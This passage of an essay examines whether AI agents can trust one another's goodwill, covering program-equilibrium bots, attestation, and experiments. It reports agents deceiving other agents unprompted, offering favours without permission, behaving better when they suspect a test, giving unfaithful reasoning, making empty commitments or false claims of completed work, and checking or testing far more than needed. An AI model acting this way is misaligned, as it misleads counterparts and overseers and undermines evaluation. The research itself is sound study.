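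Ryan also worries about responsibility. He discusses the philosopher Tavani's example of a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur, which refuses to drive through a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its software left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that people should hold companies responsible for what their systems do. In his view, people who use eBay rely on its algorithms and trust the company, and a buyer could similarly trust the supplier while merely relying on the supplier's agent. This is a good reason not to let companies blame their software. But a company is equally responsible for an agent that considers the buyer's interests and for one that ignores them, so the buyer can't tell from the company's responsibility which kind they are dealing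 with.

Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that a robot can disappoint people but cannot betray them. They hold that betrayal involves pursuing one's own interest and intending harm. This seems too strict even for people, since someone who forgets to collect a friend from hospital intends no harm and may still have betrayed her. They are more persuasive when they observe that people who trust each other can make demands on each other, and that it would be odd to tell a robot, "Treat me the way I deserve to be treated!" It is harder to say whether it would be equally odd for one AI agent to send another such a message, because the message might well change the other agent's behaviour.

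### Trusting things that have no goodwill

Some philosophers think we can trust something that has no motives. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that people can have in a rope, a calendar or the ground. It means relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because she tests it before every step. She trusts the ground when she walks on a pavement and thinks about something else. This trust is a general disposition not to question, so an occasional doubt doesn't end it.

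Nguyen also thinks that objects can betray people. When a rope fails, climbers feel something stronger than disappointment, and people speak of a failing memory as a betrayal. He argues that unquestioning trust makes a thing part of how people think and act, so its failure is like the failure of their own hands. His account describes one form of trust among others, and he does not claim that it should replace accounts based on goodwill or that ropes deserve moral criticism.

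An AI agent could presumably have something like this attitude. After a few months of good deliveries, the buyer's agent might enter the supplier's prices into its orders without comparing them with anyone else's. Guarantees could encourage this, because nobody needs to wonder who sent a quote once software checks every signature. On Nguyen's account, then, a guarantee can support a form of trust as well as reliance. But the attitude belongs entirely to the party that trusts, so we can't use the account to predict whether the supplier's agent will mention the nuts. The buyer's agent could stop questioning a supplier's agent that was overcharging it, and Kant's neighbours would have trusted him as soon as they stopped checking whether he was late.

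Whether to apply the word "trust" to machines is partly a practical choice. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) opposes doing so, arguing that the word invites people to see human qualities in AI systems and that people can rely on a system appropriately if it communicates how reliable it is. But if people can trust only persons, then strictly they can distrust only persons, and they may need a word for their suspicion of a machine. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that sets premiums with a system for predicting illness. Independent agencies have certified the system, but a customer could still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer would profit if it overestimated the customer's risk. "Distrust" seems the right word, although the customer suspects the insurer at least as much as the software.

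*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a difficulty with calling AI systems trustworthy. If trust depends only on evidence of performance, a trustworthy system is hardly different from a reliable one. If trust requires goodwill, critics can say that calling a system trustworthy is a category mistake, because an AI system is not the kind of thing that can have goodwill.

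Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, looks for a position between dismissing trust in AI altogether and applying theories of trust between people unchanged. She thinks both approaches are wrong because they leave out the moral side of dealing with such systems. A faulty thermostat makes a room uncomfortable, while a faulty self-driving car can kill someone. Donati only sketches her alternative. High stakes alone cannot justify it, since a dam can drown a town and nobody expects goodwill from it. Her point that autonomy comes in degrees seems more useful, because a car that selects one of several routes, unlike a dam, could take more or less account of the people each route endangers.

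In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, the psychologist Bertram Malle asks what a system would need to be morally trustworthy. He reports a study in which people sorted 41 words and phrases about trust into groups of their own choosing. The words fell into five clusters, which he labels competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. He treats the last three as moral. To be ethical, a language model would have to represent the norms of particular communities and situations and update them from feedback. To be transparent, it would have to monitor itself, explain itself and tell the truth. To be benevolent, it would need social manners, suitable goals, empathy and the ability to see things from another's perspective. Malle leaves open whether language models can meet these requirements.

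He considers it critical whether people attribute trustworthiness to such models at all, and reports that about 70 per cent of people consider robots and AI suitable targets of blame. About 20 per cent decline to judge a robot's moral trustworthiness, and more do so when the robot is simple. These figures measure what people attribute to machines, which may differ from what the machines have. Politeness is especially poor evidence of benevolence in a language model, because the model can learn polite phrases from its training text without giving any weight to the interests of the person it addresses.

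### Goodwill as a disposition

Goodwill can be defined by what it does, which avoids the dispute about feelings. On this functional definition, an agent has goodwill towards another party if it has a stable disposition to give weight to that party's interests, including in situations that nobody has tested. The agent must recognise those interests and act on them even when doing so sets back its own aims. The disposition must also persist when circumstances change, such as when the agent is no longer rewarded for being helpful.

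Replacing the brackets on the parts list with cheaper ones would save the buyer $650. Suppose it would also reduce the supplier's profit by $200. If the supplier's agent values each dollar the buyer saves as much as 40 cents of the supplier's profit, it will mention the cheaper brackets, because it values the saving at $260, which is more than the $200 loss. An agent that values the buyer's dollar at 20 cents will keep quiet, because it values the same saving at only $130. Both agents give the buyer some weight, so silence on one occasion doesn't prove a lack of goodwill. The supplier may also have told its agent not to give away profit. In that case the agent resembles Baier's shopkeeper, who wants his customers unharmed only as long as this doesn't reduce his profits.

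Critics object that such talk attaches mental terms to mere behaviour. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how easily this happens. Someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make her so ill that she had to go to hospital. With suitable payoffs, she and the virus seem to be playing a game in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would think she owes it anything in return.

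The functional definition handles the virus fairly well. If mild illness became worse for her than severe illness, the virus would not change its behaviour to suit her, so it gives her interests no weight. An agent with functional goodwill would behave differently if the buyer's interests were different. For example, it would recommend zinc-plated brackets for a dry casing and stainless steel for a wet one. Someone who says that an agent has goodwill in this sense is therefore predicting what it will do in new cases as well as summarising its past behaviour, and the prediction could be false.

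Hardin considered almost exactly this kind of machine and wrote, in a passage Hatherley quotes, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests. He might still rely on it heavily, he said. Programming can't be the whole objection, since people also get much of their kindness from an upbringing they did not choose. Perhaps the problem is that the automaton has no interests of its own, so it cannot make someone else's interests part of them. Jones's later account is easier to satisfy, because it requires that a party treat another's dependence as a reason to act. A machine could do so in the functional sense, although Ryan would deny that anything counts as a reason for a system to which nothing matters.

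Most of this disagreement has no effect on the buyer's order. If the supplier's agent reliably mentions mismatched nuts, the buyer benefits whether or not the agent feels anything. But Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment depends on whether someone was wronged, and the functional definition is not enough to show that the supplier's agent would wrong the buyer's agent by keeping quiet.

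### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, who cannot see into each other's minds to check for goodwill, programs can sometimes read each other's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. He considered games in which each player submits a program, and the programs read each other before choosing a move.

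The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about their own payoffs and know nothing about each other will therefore both defect in a single game, though each would do better if they both cooperated.

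Now suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, so each player gets 2. If a player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. This sustains cooperation even though the game is played only once and no court enforces it.

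The arrangement is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a trivial change to one copy, such as an added comment, makes the other defect against it. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but two programs that do this naively will simulate each other forever. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that programs that simulate their opponents are relatively robust, because they treat two opponents the same if those opponents act the same.

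FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the system of arithmetic it uses for proofs is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each waits for a proof about the other, so one might expect them to be stuck or to defect. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". The way the programs work gives

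□A → B and □B → A.

A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so both programs would cooperate. In symbols,

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is "A and B", so the system proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. The two programs can be written in different programming languages, because the argument depends only on what they do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have since checked such results in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and have automated writing cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

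### Whether code reveals goodwill or replaces it

FairBot works without goodwill and doesn't test for it in its opponents. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of FairBot's general type respond only to how their opponents behave. Such programs treat an opponent that cooperates out of concern the same as one that cooperates out of calculation, if the two would behave alike towards every program.

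A program that did care about the other player might add to its own payoff the other player's payoff multiplied by a weight a. Against a cooperator, cooperating would then be worth 2 + 2a to it and defecting 3. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 3a and defecting 1 + a. In both cases it prefers to cooperate when a is greater than one half. Barasz and colleagues mention in a footnote that this kind of concern changes the payoffs, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

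A program with a weight of 0.6 will therefore cooperate with anyone, including a program that always defects. Anyone who reads the line containing the weight can see this, so simple code can reveal functional goodwill, at least within one game. But the caring program may not benefit from having its goodwill recognized. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. It cannot prove the second condition for the caring program, which would cooperate even with a program that always defects, so it defects, taking 3 and leaving the caring program with nothing.

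Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot to FairBot, and their story about the cold virus is meant to show that exploiting an unconditional cooperator need not be objectionable. The story is convincing for a virus but less convincing for a party with interests of its own, and they accept that concern for the other party would change the case. A reader of PrudentBot's code can at least see that it gives no weight to the other player's losses.

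Code can therefore be used in two ways. A proof that the other program will cooperate makes its goodwill unnecessary for that move, as a binding contract would. Code that shows how the program weighs another party's interests is evidence about moves that nobody has yet considered. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a proof is enough because there are only two moves, both known in advance. But with the parts list, to prove that the supplier's agent will mention every problem that matters to the buyer, someone would first have to define those problems precisely, and the buyer wants help partly because it doesn't know what they are.

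No one can produce even the simpler proofs for agents built on language models. Barasz and colleagues warn that their setting is artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long computations. Attestation could help with the exchange, but it would not make the model easier to reason about. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and the same code can run a helpful model or a dishonest one. The difference is in billions of weights, and nobody knows how to derive from them a proof that the agent will be frank about brackets.

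### Evidence from an attested model

A counterpart can learn about a language model indirectly. Attestation shows that the supplier's agent runs on a model with a particular fingerprint. If an independent evaluator has tested the model with that fingerprint and published the results, the buyer's agent can treat them as evidence about the supplier's agent. The results might show, for example, that the model pointed out a costly mistake in 290 of 300 test orders.

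This resembles what Pettit called a file, the record of someone's past behaviour that he thought strangers online could not keep. A model's file can be better than a person's. Thousands of copies of the same model may be at work, so what evaluators learn from one copy bears on all of them. They can also do something they can't do with a person, which is to start the model from the same state many times and change one detail each time, for example to see whether it is more careful when it seems to be watched.

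If a model fails in a proportion f of cases, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1 per cent, the chance of passing 300 tests is about 5 per cent. Three hundred passes without a failure are therefore good evidence that the model fails in less than about 1 per cent of cases, provided the tests resemble the cases the buyer cares about.

The proviso matters because goodwill was supposed to cover untested situations. Paaßen and colleagues argue that a person can reasonably trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. They also point out that people use language models far outside any task the models were trained for. A model that is frank about bolts may not be frank about a late shipment. Evaluators can test many unrelated situations, and consistent results across them would be better evidence of a general disposition than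 another thousand orders for bolts, though the conclusion would still be an inference from a sample.

### Instructions and divided loyalties

An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on whatever else it has read. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents assign work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have privately told colleagues that they will not work with a third, Bob, because he has harassed them. Their agents can read these messages, but one of the two women must be paired with Bob, and other agents keep asking why an agent refuses a pairing. An agent in this position cannot simultaneously be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the assignment she wants.

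When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 71 per cent of the agents running on openly available models disclosed the real reason. A general instruction to keep private matters private reduced this to 29 per cent, and a strong, specific one to 1 per cent. Attesting the weights alone would not have let a counterpart predict the agents' behaviour, since the weights were the same in each condition.

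This doesn't show that the models lacked a stable disposition. A discreet person also says less after being asked to keep a secret, and people think her more trustworthy for it. A stable disposition can produce different behaviour in different circumstances, if the differences make sense given what the agent cares about. But to use an evaluation, the counterpart has to know the agent's circumstances. A supplier could include its standing instructions in the attested program, though it could hardly attest in advance every message its agent will read later. Alice's agent learned about Bob from such messages.

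The agents' false reasons are more worrying for a counterpart. Of 140 agents running on openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those made false or misleading claims, for example about who was better suited to a task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. An observer might say that Alice's agent showed goodwill towards Alice by protecting her from harassment, but it did so by misleading the other agents.

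Goodwill towards a user is therefore weak evidence of goodwill towards a counterpart, and could even count against it. An evaluation showing that a model serves its users devotedly might reassure the supplier but alarm the buyer. The buyer needs tests in which the model acts for one party and can help or mislead another. Friendly behaviour in such tests could still be strategic, as Taraz and colleagues note that cooperative gestures between their agents may have been.

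### Models that recognise a test

Evaluations are also less informative if a model can tell that someone is testing it. Taraz and colleagues often saw their agents write that they might be in an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time. Malhotra and Murnighan found a similar problem with binding contracts, under which good and bad partners behave alike.

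The earlier calculation about contracts can be adapted to show the effect. Suppose half of all models are always frank, while the others are frank in every test they recognise and in a quarter of other cases. If the less frank models never recognise a test, two passes raise the chance that a model is always frank from 50 to about 94 per cent. If they recognise four tests in five, they pass 85 per cent of the time, and two passes raise the chance only to 58 per cent. Ten passes raise it to about 84 per cent. The last two figures assume that a model which recognises one test is no more likely to recognise another. If all the tests share some feature, such as an oddly tidy parts list, a model that notices it will pass every one, and further tests of the same kind add no evidence that the model is frank.

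Models can also make the opposite mistake. Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, on agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation while they were acting on the real internet and affecting real people. An agent's disposition to consider others' interests is of limited use if the agent may conclude that those others aren't real.

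### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it seems to be the closest we can get to reading their motives. If the supplier's agent wrote, "The customer will waste money on these nuts, so I should say something", the buyer would have some reason to think well of it. But the written reasoning may leave out what produced the decision. Taraz and colleagues call such reasoning fragile as evidence and not always faithful, so they defined deception by its effect on others rather than by intent.

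Their transcripts show how hard it would be to tell what an agent intended. Agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim that would help their employee, then concluded that the claim was not false and made it anyway. In a person we would call this motivated reasoning, and people disagree about whether someone who has talked himself into a convenient belief is lying. An outsider who read only the agent's conclusion might think the agent was honest.

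A counterpart may not be able to read an agent's reasoning, because the developers of some leading models do not release it in full. The closed models that Taraz and colleagues tested, for example, do not expose their raw reasoning.

Researchers can also look for signs of a motive in the numbers a model computes as it works. One method is to collect these numbers in many labelled examples and train a simple classifier to tell the examples apart. To look for goodwill, researchers would need examples with and without it, which they could label only by the model's behaviour. The classifier might then pick up politeness, or the mere presence of a customer in the conversation. A trusted evaluator could still use the method to check whether a model computes something different when it recognises a test, which its answers alone would not show. The buyer's agent could not do this itself without access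 to the model's weights, which most suppliers would refuse to give.

The buyer's agent can run small tests, however. It could add a few known mistakes to its ordinary enquiries and see whether the supplier's agent mentions them. These tests would be hard to recognise, because real parts lists contain mistakes too. Pointing out mismatched nuts would reveal little about goodwill, since it costs the supplier almost nothing and may save it a return. Pointing out an unnecessarily expensive bracket would reveal more, because it costs the supplier money. Even then, the supplier may have told its agent to be frank because it hopes for years of orders, the kind of interest Hardin described. To distinguish that interest from goodwill, the buyer would have to see how the agent behaves when it expects no further business, and by then the buyer may have little use for the answer.

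## How language-model agents treat reliable and unreliable partners, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can observe how an agent treats a partner that lets it down even when they doubt the agent's motives. Early experiments used trust games that economists had already tried with people. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reported that language models, and GPT-4 in particular, played much as people do. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in games of the same kind, in which players weigh self-interest against trust and reciprocity.

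Results like these are hard to interpret because a model that has learned from human writing could imitate what people do in a famous game without expecting anything of its partner. Even people's choices in such games are ambiguous, since many of Dunning's senders seem to have passed their money on to avoid insulting a stranger. By 2026, some researchers had turned to tasks in which an agent could pay to check its partner's work.

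### Paying to check a partner

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) treats not paying for a check as a sign of trust. In the experiment, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent can solve one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For the other parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

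Copies of one model play A, B and C. A script plays D and gives right or wrong answers on a schedule that Chen sets. The other agents can infer that D was wrong only when a check produces a different answer or a volunteer dies.

Some models check often whoever their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If a model that remembered D's good record checked less than its copy, Chen counted the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

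| Model | Memoryless copy | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked. GPT-5.4 mini's drop was small, and Chen's paper contradicts itself about whether chance could explain it.

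After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D's puzzle. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times on each schedule of failures, so the differences between models are descriptive. Confidence in D does not fully explain the fall in checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's memoryless copy aimed only 3 per cent of its checks at D's puzzle, so nearly all the checks that Gemini later stopped making must have been on other copies of itself.

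The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Two adjacent failures left more suspicion of D than two spread apart, although the total number of checks was almost the same. When D failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D in the games D got right. When D failed in games one and five, the figure was 24 per cent. For Claude Opus the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. The pattern was less clear when D failed in games four and five. Opus aimed only 27 per cent of its checks at D in that case, but this average includes three games before anything had gone wrong.

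Chen suggests that agents carry forward a brief description of their partner, such as "D is unreliable", rather than a count of its failures. But an agent that only made predictions might react the same way if it thought partners could break down temporarily. Two failures in a row would then suggest a fault, while two isolated failures would suggest bad luck.

Chen defines trust behaviourally and makes no claims about the agents' beliefs or about trust in its fuller human sense. Most philosophers would say that the experiment measures reliance. D is scripted to fail, and the game gives no reason for its failures. An agent can learn that the fourth answer is often wrong, but not whether D was careless or wanted the others to lose. Nguyen's account is an exception, because an agent that stops checking a partner with a good record has something like the unquestioning attitude that he calls trust.

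### When a check is worth its cost

Frequent checking did not keep agents safe in Chen's game. In the games with an unreliable D, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about three times as many checks as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often. Only 44 per cent of its agents survived, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. This result depends on the rules, which eliminate a player whenever nobody volunteers. Without that penalty, the same caution might do little harm.

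To say that an agent checks too much, one needs to know how much checking would be right. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which this can be calculated. In each one, a model makes three decisions in turn about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or take over. The model knows the chances of failure and the cost of every outcome. If h is everything the model has been told, done and observed so far, the expected cost of an action a is

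Q(h, a) = C(h, a) + E[V(h′)],

where C is the expected immediate cost, h′ is the situation after the action and any feedback, and V(h′) is the lowest expected cost that the model can still achieve from there. The best action has the lowest Q. Chu and Huang worked backwards from the last decision to find it.

A test is worth buying only if it is expected to reduce later losses by more than its fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by 0.046. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed what the model should do next.

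Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner by working with it. In a route-planning scenario, reserving the routes of two advisers costs slightly less at first than relying on one of them (1.837 against 1.860). But if the model relies on one adviser, it finds out whether that adviser's route worked, which lowers the total expected cost of the three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 made the better first choice in only one of the fifteen scenarios with this structure, although it readily paid for tests labelled as audits. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better first choice in all fifteen, and chose optimally at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Qwen3.8 27B chose optimally at all three stages in 56.5 per cent of the 324.

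In one contract scenario, the cheapest choice is to keep the existing contract after a partner succeeds and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the incentive contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They responded to the evidence but bought more protection than it justified. A buyer's agent with this habit might demand every available guarantee even for a small, routine order.

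The scoring makes this a test of reliance. The best choice depends only on probabilities and losses, so it would be the same if the partner were a pump that was just as likely to fail. Some scenarios involve commitments or things entrusted to a partner, but the partner's reasons matter only if they change the expected loss.

### What an agent's promise is worth

Agents also rely on what their partners say they will do. If trust means relying on someone to meet a commitment, as Hawley holds, an agent's promise might be enough for trust without any evidence of goodwill. But the agent may have no means of keeping its promise.

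*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. For example, a chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run again until the user writes. Unlike a broken promise, an empty commitment is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it, so a researcher can detect one by comparing the agent's reply with its configuration, without waiting to see what happens.

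Tang and colleagues collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as asking an assistant to say when a job finishes, and tested them in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a calculator. Each of the other three had the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff.

Four small open models, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7 per cent. The software that labelled the replies was stricter than human reviewers, but a correction that favours the models still leaves the rate at 31.5 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent, mostly because it told users it could not do what they wanted. It was also the judge,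 so it marked its own replies.

Even with a scheduler, the small models promised a reminder without setting one in about 8 per cent of the commitments that needed a scheduler. Information about when they could run lowered the models' failure rate to 25 per cent in the setup without tools but made no difference in the setup with a scheduler. Strict instructions to use the scheduler or refuse worked better, but they also led models to decline reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones removed more failures with fewer needless refusals.

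Tang and colleagues studied promises to people, but a buyer's agent would face the same difficulty. Suppose the supplier's agent signs the message "We will tell you if the shipment is late", but nothing at the supplier monitors shipments. The signature proves who made the promise, but the buyer's agent would wait for a warning that could never come. Whether we say that the supplier's agent has no commitment, because it cannot do what it promised, or that it has one it is certain to break, relying on the promise would be a mistake.

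Technical guarantees could help, because whether a promise is empty depends on the agent's configuration. If the supplier attests which tools its agent has and provides a signed record that the agent has scheduled the check, the buyer's agent has good evidence that the shipment will be monitored. That gives it reason to rely on the promise, and perhaps to trust the supplier's agent on Hawley's account, but no evidence of why the supplier's agent made the promise.

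Agents may also disagree about whether a statement is a promise. *When Agents Lie* examined repeated games in which agents announce their intentions publicly and write private plans. Some models treated the announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no commitment. When a group included both kinds of model, the mismatch caused payoff differences that lasted all ten rounds. A model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate from nearly all its announcements in another, so a good record in one setting may be a poor guide to a model's behavior in another.

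*From Apology to Action* (2026) separates what agents say after a failure from what they do next, because an agent can give "repair trust" as its reason for apologising and then defect.

An agent's promise can also be unreliable because the person who would have to keep it never agreed to it. In a simulated company built by Taraz and colleagues, the agents for two employees, Alice and Carol, each tried to keep their own employee from having to work with Bob. Thirty-one of 180 agents offered the other employee a favour, such as a review of her work, all without permission from the employee who would have to do it. The offers almost never worked. The other agent mentioned an offer among its reasons for giving way in only one run.

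Of the 107 open-model agents that gave false or misleading reasons for avoiding Bob, 41 made false claims and 66 misled the others using only true statements. Another 28 tried to avoid him without deceiving anyone, usually by declining to explain themselves. Stronger confidentiality instructions protected the secret, but the share of agents that avoided deception fell from 38 per cent without them to about 20 per cent with either version. When "never lie on Alice's behalf" was added to the strongest version, the rate of false claims stayed at about 30 per cent.

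This misleading talk rarely led to a valid assignment. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with one, because both agents usually refused to give way.

In another version, Alice's agent could accept a meeting that was easy to move and then use it as an excuse to avoid Bob. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in eight runs out of ten, although 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. Kimi K3 rarely used the excuse, though all its agents had deceived in the main experiment. As in *When Agents Lie*, honesty in one situation poorly predicted honesty in another.

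Taraz and colleagues come closer to studying motives than Chen or Chu and Huang do. Some of their agents' reasoning includes doubts about whether another agent's stated reasons are its real ones, which goes beyond estimating how often a partner fails. But the experiment measures how honest agents are, not how much other agents rely on them. Whether an agent relies less on a partner because of that partner's motives remains untested.

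### Failing by mistake and failing for gain

Language models can take motives into account in simple cases. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models about strangers, close companions and others who recommended a product, some of whom stood to earn money from it. Models that did not reason step by step discounted the advice much as people do. They did far worse with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube, where their judgments hardly matched those of an ideal reasoner. The reasoner represents benevolence as the weight a speaker gives to the listener's outcomes, which is close to the functional definition of goodwill.

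In these experiments, however, a speaker's motive is a clue to whether the advice is good, so even an agent that cared only about reliability would discount a paid recommendation. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) compared helpful and malicious advisers, whose advice also differed in quality. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) examines whether agents can learn to tell a covert adversary from cooperative counterparts over repeated negotiations. The agents have to infer motive from their counterparts' behavior.

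To distinguish reliance from trust in a partner's goodwill, an experimenter would need two partners that fail equally often for different reasons, and would have to let the agent see those reasons. Chen's game could be adapted for this. Two versions of D would each give a wrong answer in one game in five. One would miscalculate, while the other would find the right answer but submit a wrong one to earn an extra coin. After each game, the agent would read D's working, which would show the reason for any wrong answer.

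The partner that miscalculates should also receive a coin when it is wrong, or the agent might only be reacting to the selfish partner's gain. The experimenter should state the failure rate in advance and keep it fixed. Otherwise, the agent might check the selfish partner more because it expects the cheating to get worse, which would still be a judgment about reliability. The experimenter should also ask the agent afterwards why each partner failed, since an agent that had not noticed the difference could not respond to it.

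If a wrong answer costs the agent 10 coins and either partner fails one time in five, a check that always catches the mistake saves 2 coins on average. The experimenter could raise the price of a check until the agent stopped buying. If the agent stopped at 2 coins for the partner that miscalculates and at 3 for the selfish one, it would be acting as though a selfish failure cost 15 coins instead of 10. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found a similar gap in people, who wanted better odds when the outcome depended on a partner than when it depended on a draw from an urn.

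The test would need much larger samples than Chen's. An experimenter would need about 390 independent decisions for each kind of partner to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in checking from 40 to 50 per cent of games at the usual significance level.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although researchers already have some of the methods it would need. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) automated either the requests for information between agents or the replies to them, to distinguish agents that couldn't do a task from agents that failed to cooperate. Some models did nearly as well as possible once the replies were automatic, which suggests that they had been withholding help they could easily have given. The private plans in *When Agents Lie* could also reveal motives. In the games with the most deception, agents had already planned to break more than 90 per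 cent of the announcements they broke.

On accounts that make motives central to trust, agents that treated the two partners alike would show no sign of anything beyond reliance. Equal treatment would not count against trust on Hawley's account, since both partners fail to meet their commitments and she regards their motives as irrelevant. If agents checked the selfish partner more, they would be responding to the reason for a failure as well as its likelihood. This would not show that they felt betrayed, because a model could have learned the pattern from stories about people, and anyone who objects to mental vocabulary for software could describe the result without it.

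A second stage could test whether agents apply what they have learned about motives to new situations. The experimenter would stop announcing the failure rate, then raise the selfish partner's reward in some games and make the puzzles harder in others. An agent that understood why its partners failed would check the selfish partner more often when the reward rose and the other partner more often when the puzzles got harder. Hardin could still call this a judgment about interests and competence. But a buyer's agent would need the same ability to guess whether a supplier's agent that points out mismatched nuts will also mention the cheaper brackets.

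## What is lost when goodwill cannot be assessed

An agent that cannot assess a counterpart's goodwill can still check its signatures, hold its deposit and count its mistakes. The benefits of trust for people help show what the agent lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists easier cooperation, close attachments, knowledge gained from what others say, and autonomy, which people develop only among others they can trust to support it. These benefits normally require justified trust, and they matter most to people who cannot enforce a contract, such as infants and the severely ill.

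A purchasing agent forms no attachments, so part of this list does not apply to it. But it may still miss out on help that nobody specified. It may be unable to tell whether a failure was malicious, or to make a counterpart more trustworthy by trusting it. When a deal goes badly, it may be unclear whether anyone has been wronged.

### Help that nobody specified

Much of what people want from each other is too hard to describe in advance for a guarantee to cover, as with Baier's plumber. Suppose a manufacturer's shipment of pump parts gets stuck at a port on a Friday night. The supplier's agent could send replacements from another warehouse at the manufacturer's expense, but only if the manufacturer's agent has already given it discretion to spend money when something unexpected happens. A well-disposed agent would use that discretion to keep the assembly line running, while an ill-disposed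 one might use it to get rid of the supplier's most expensive old stock.

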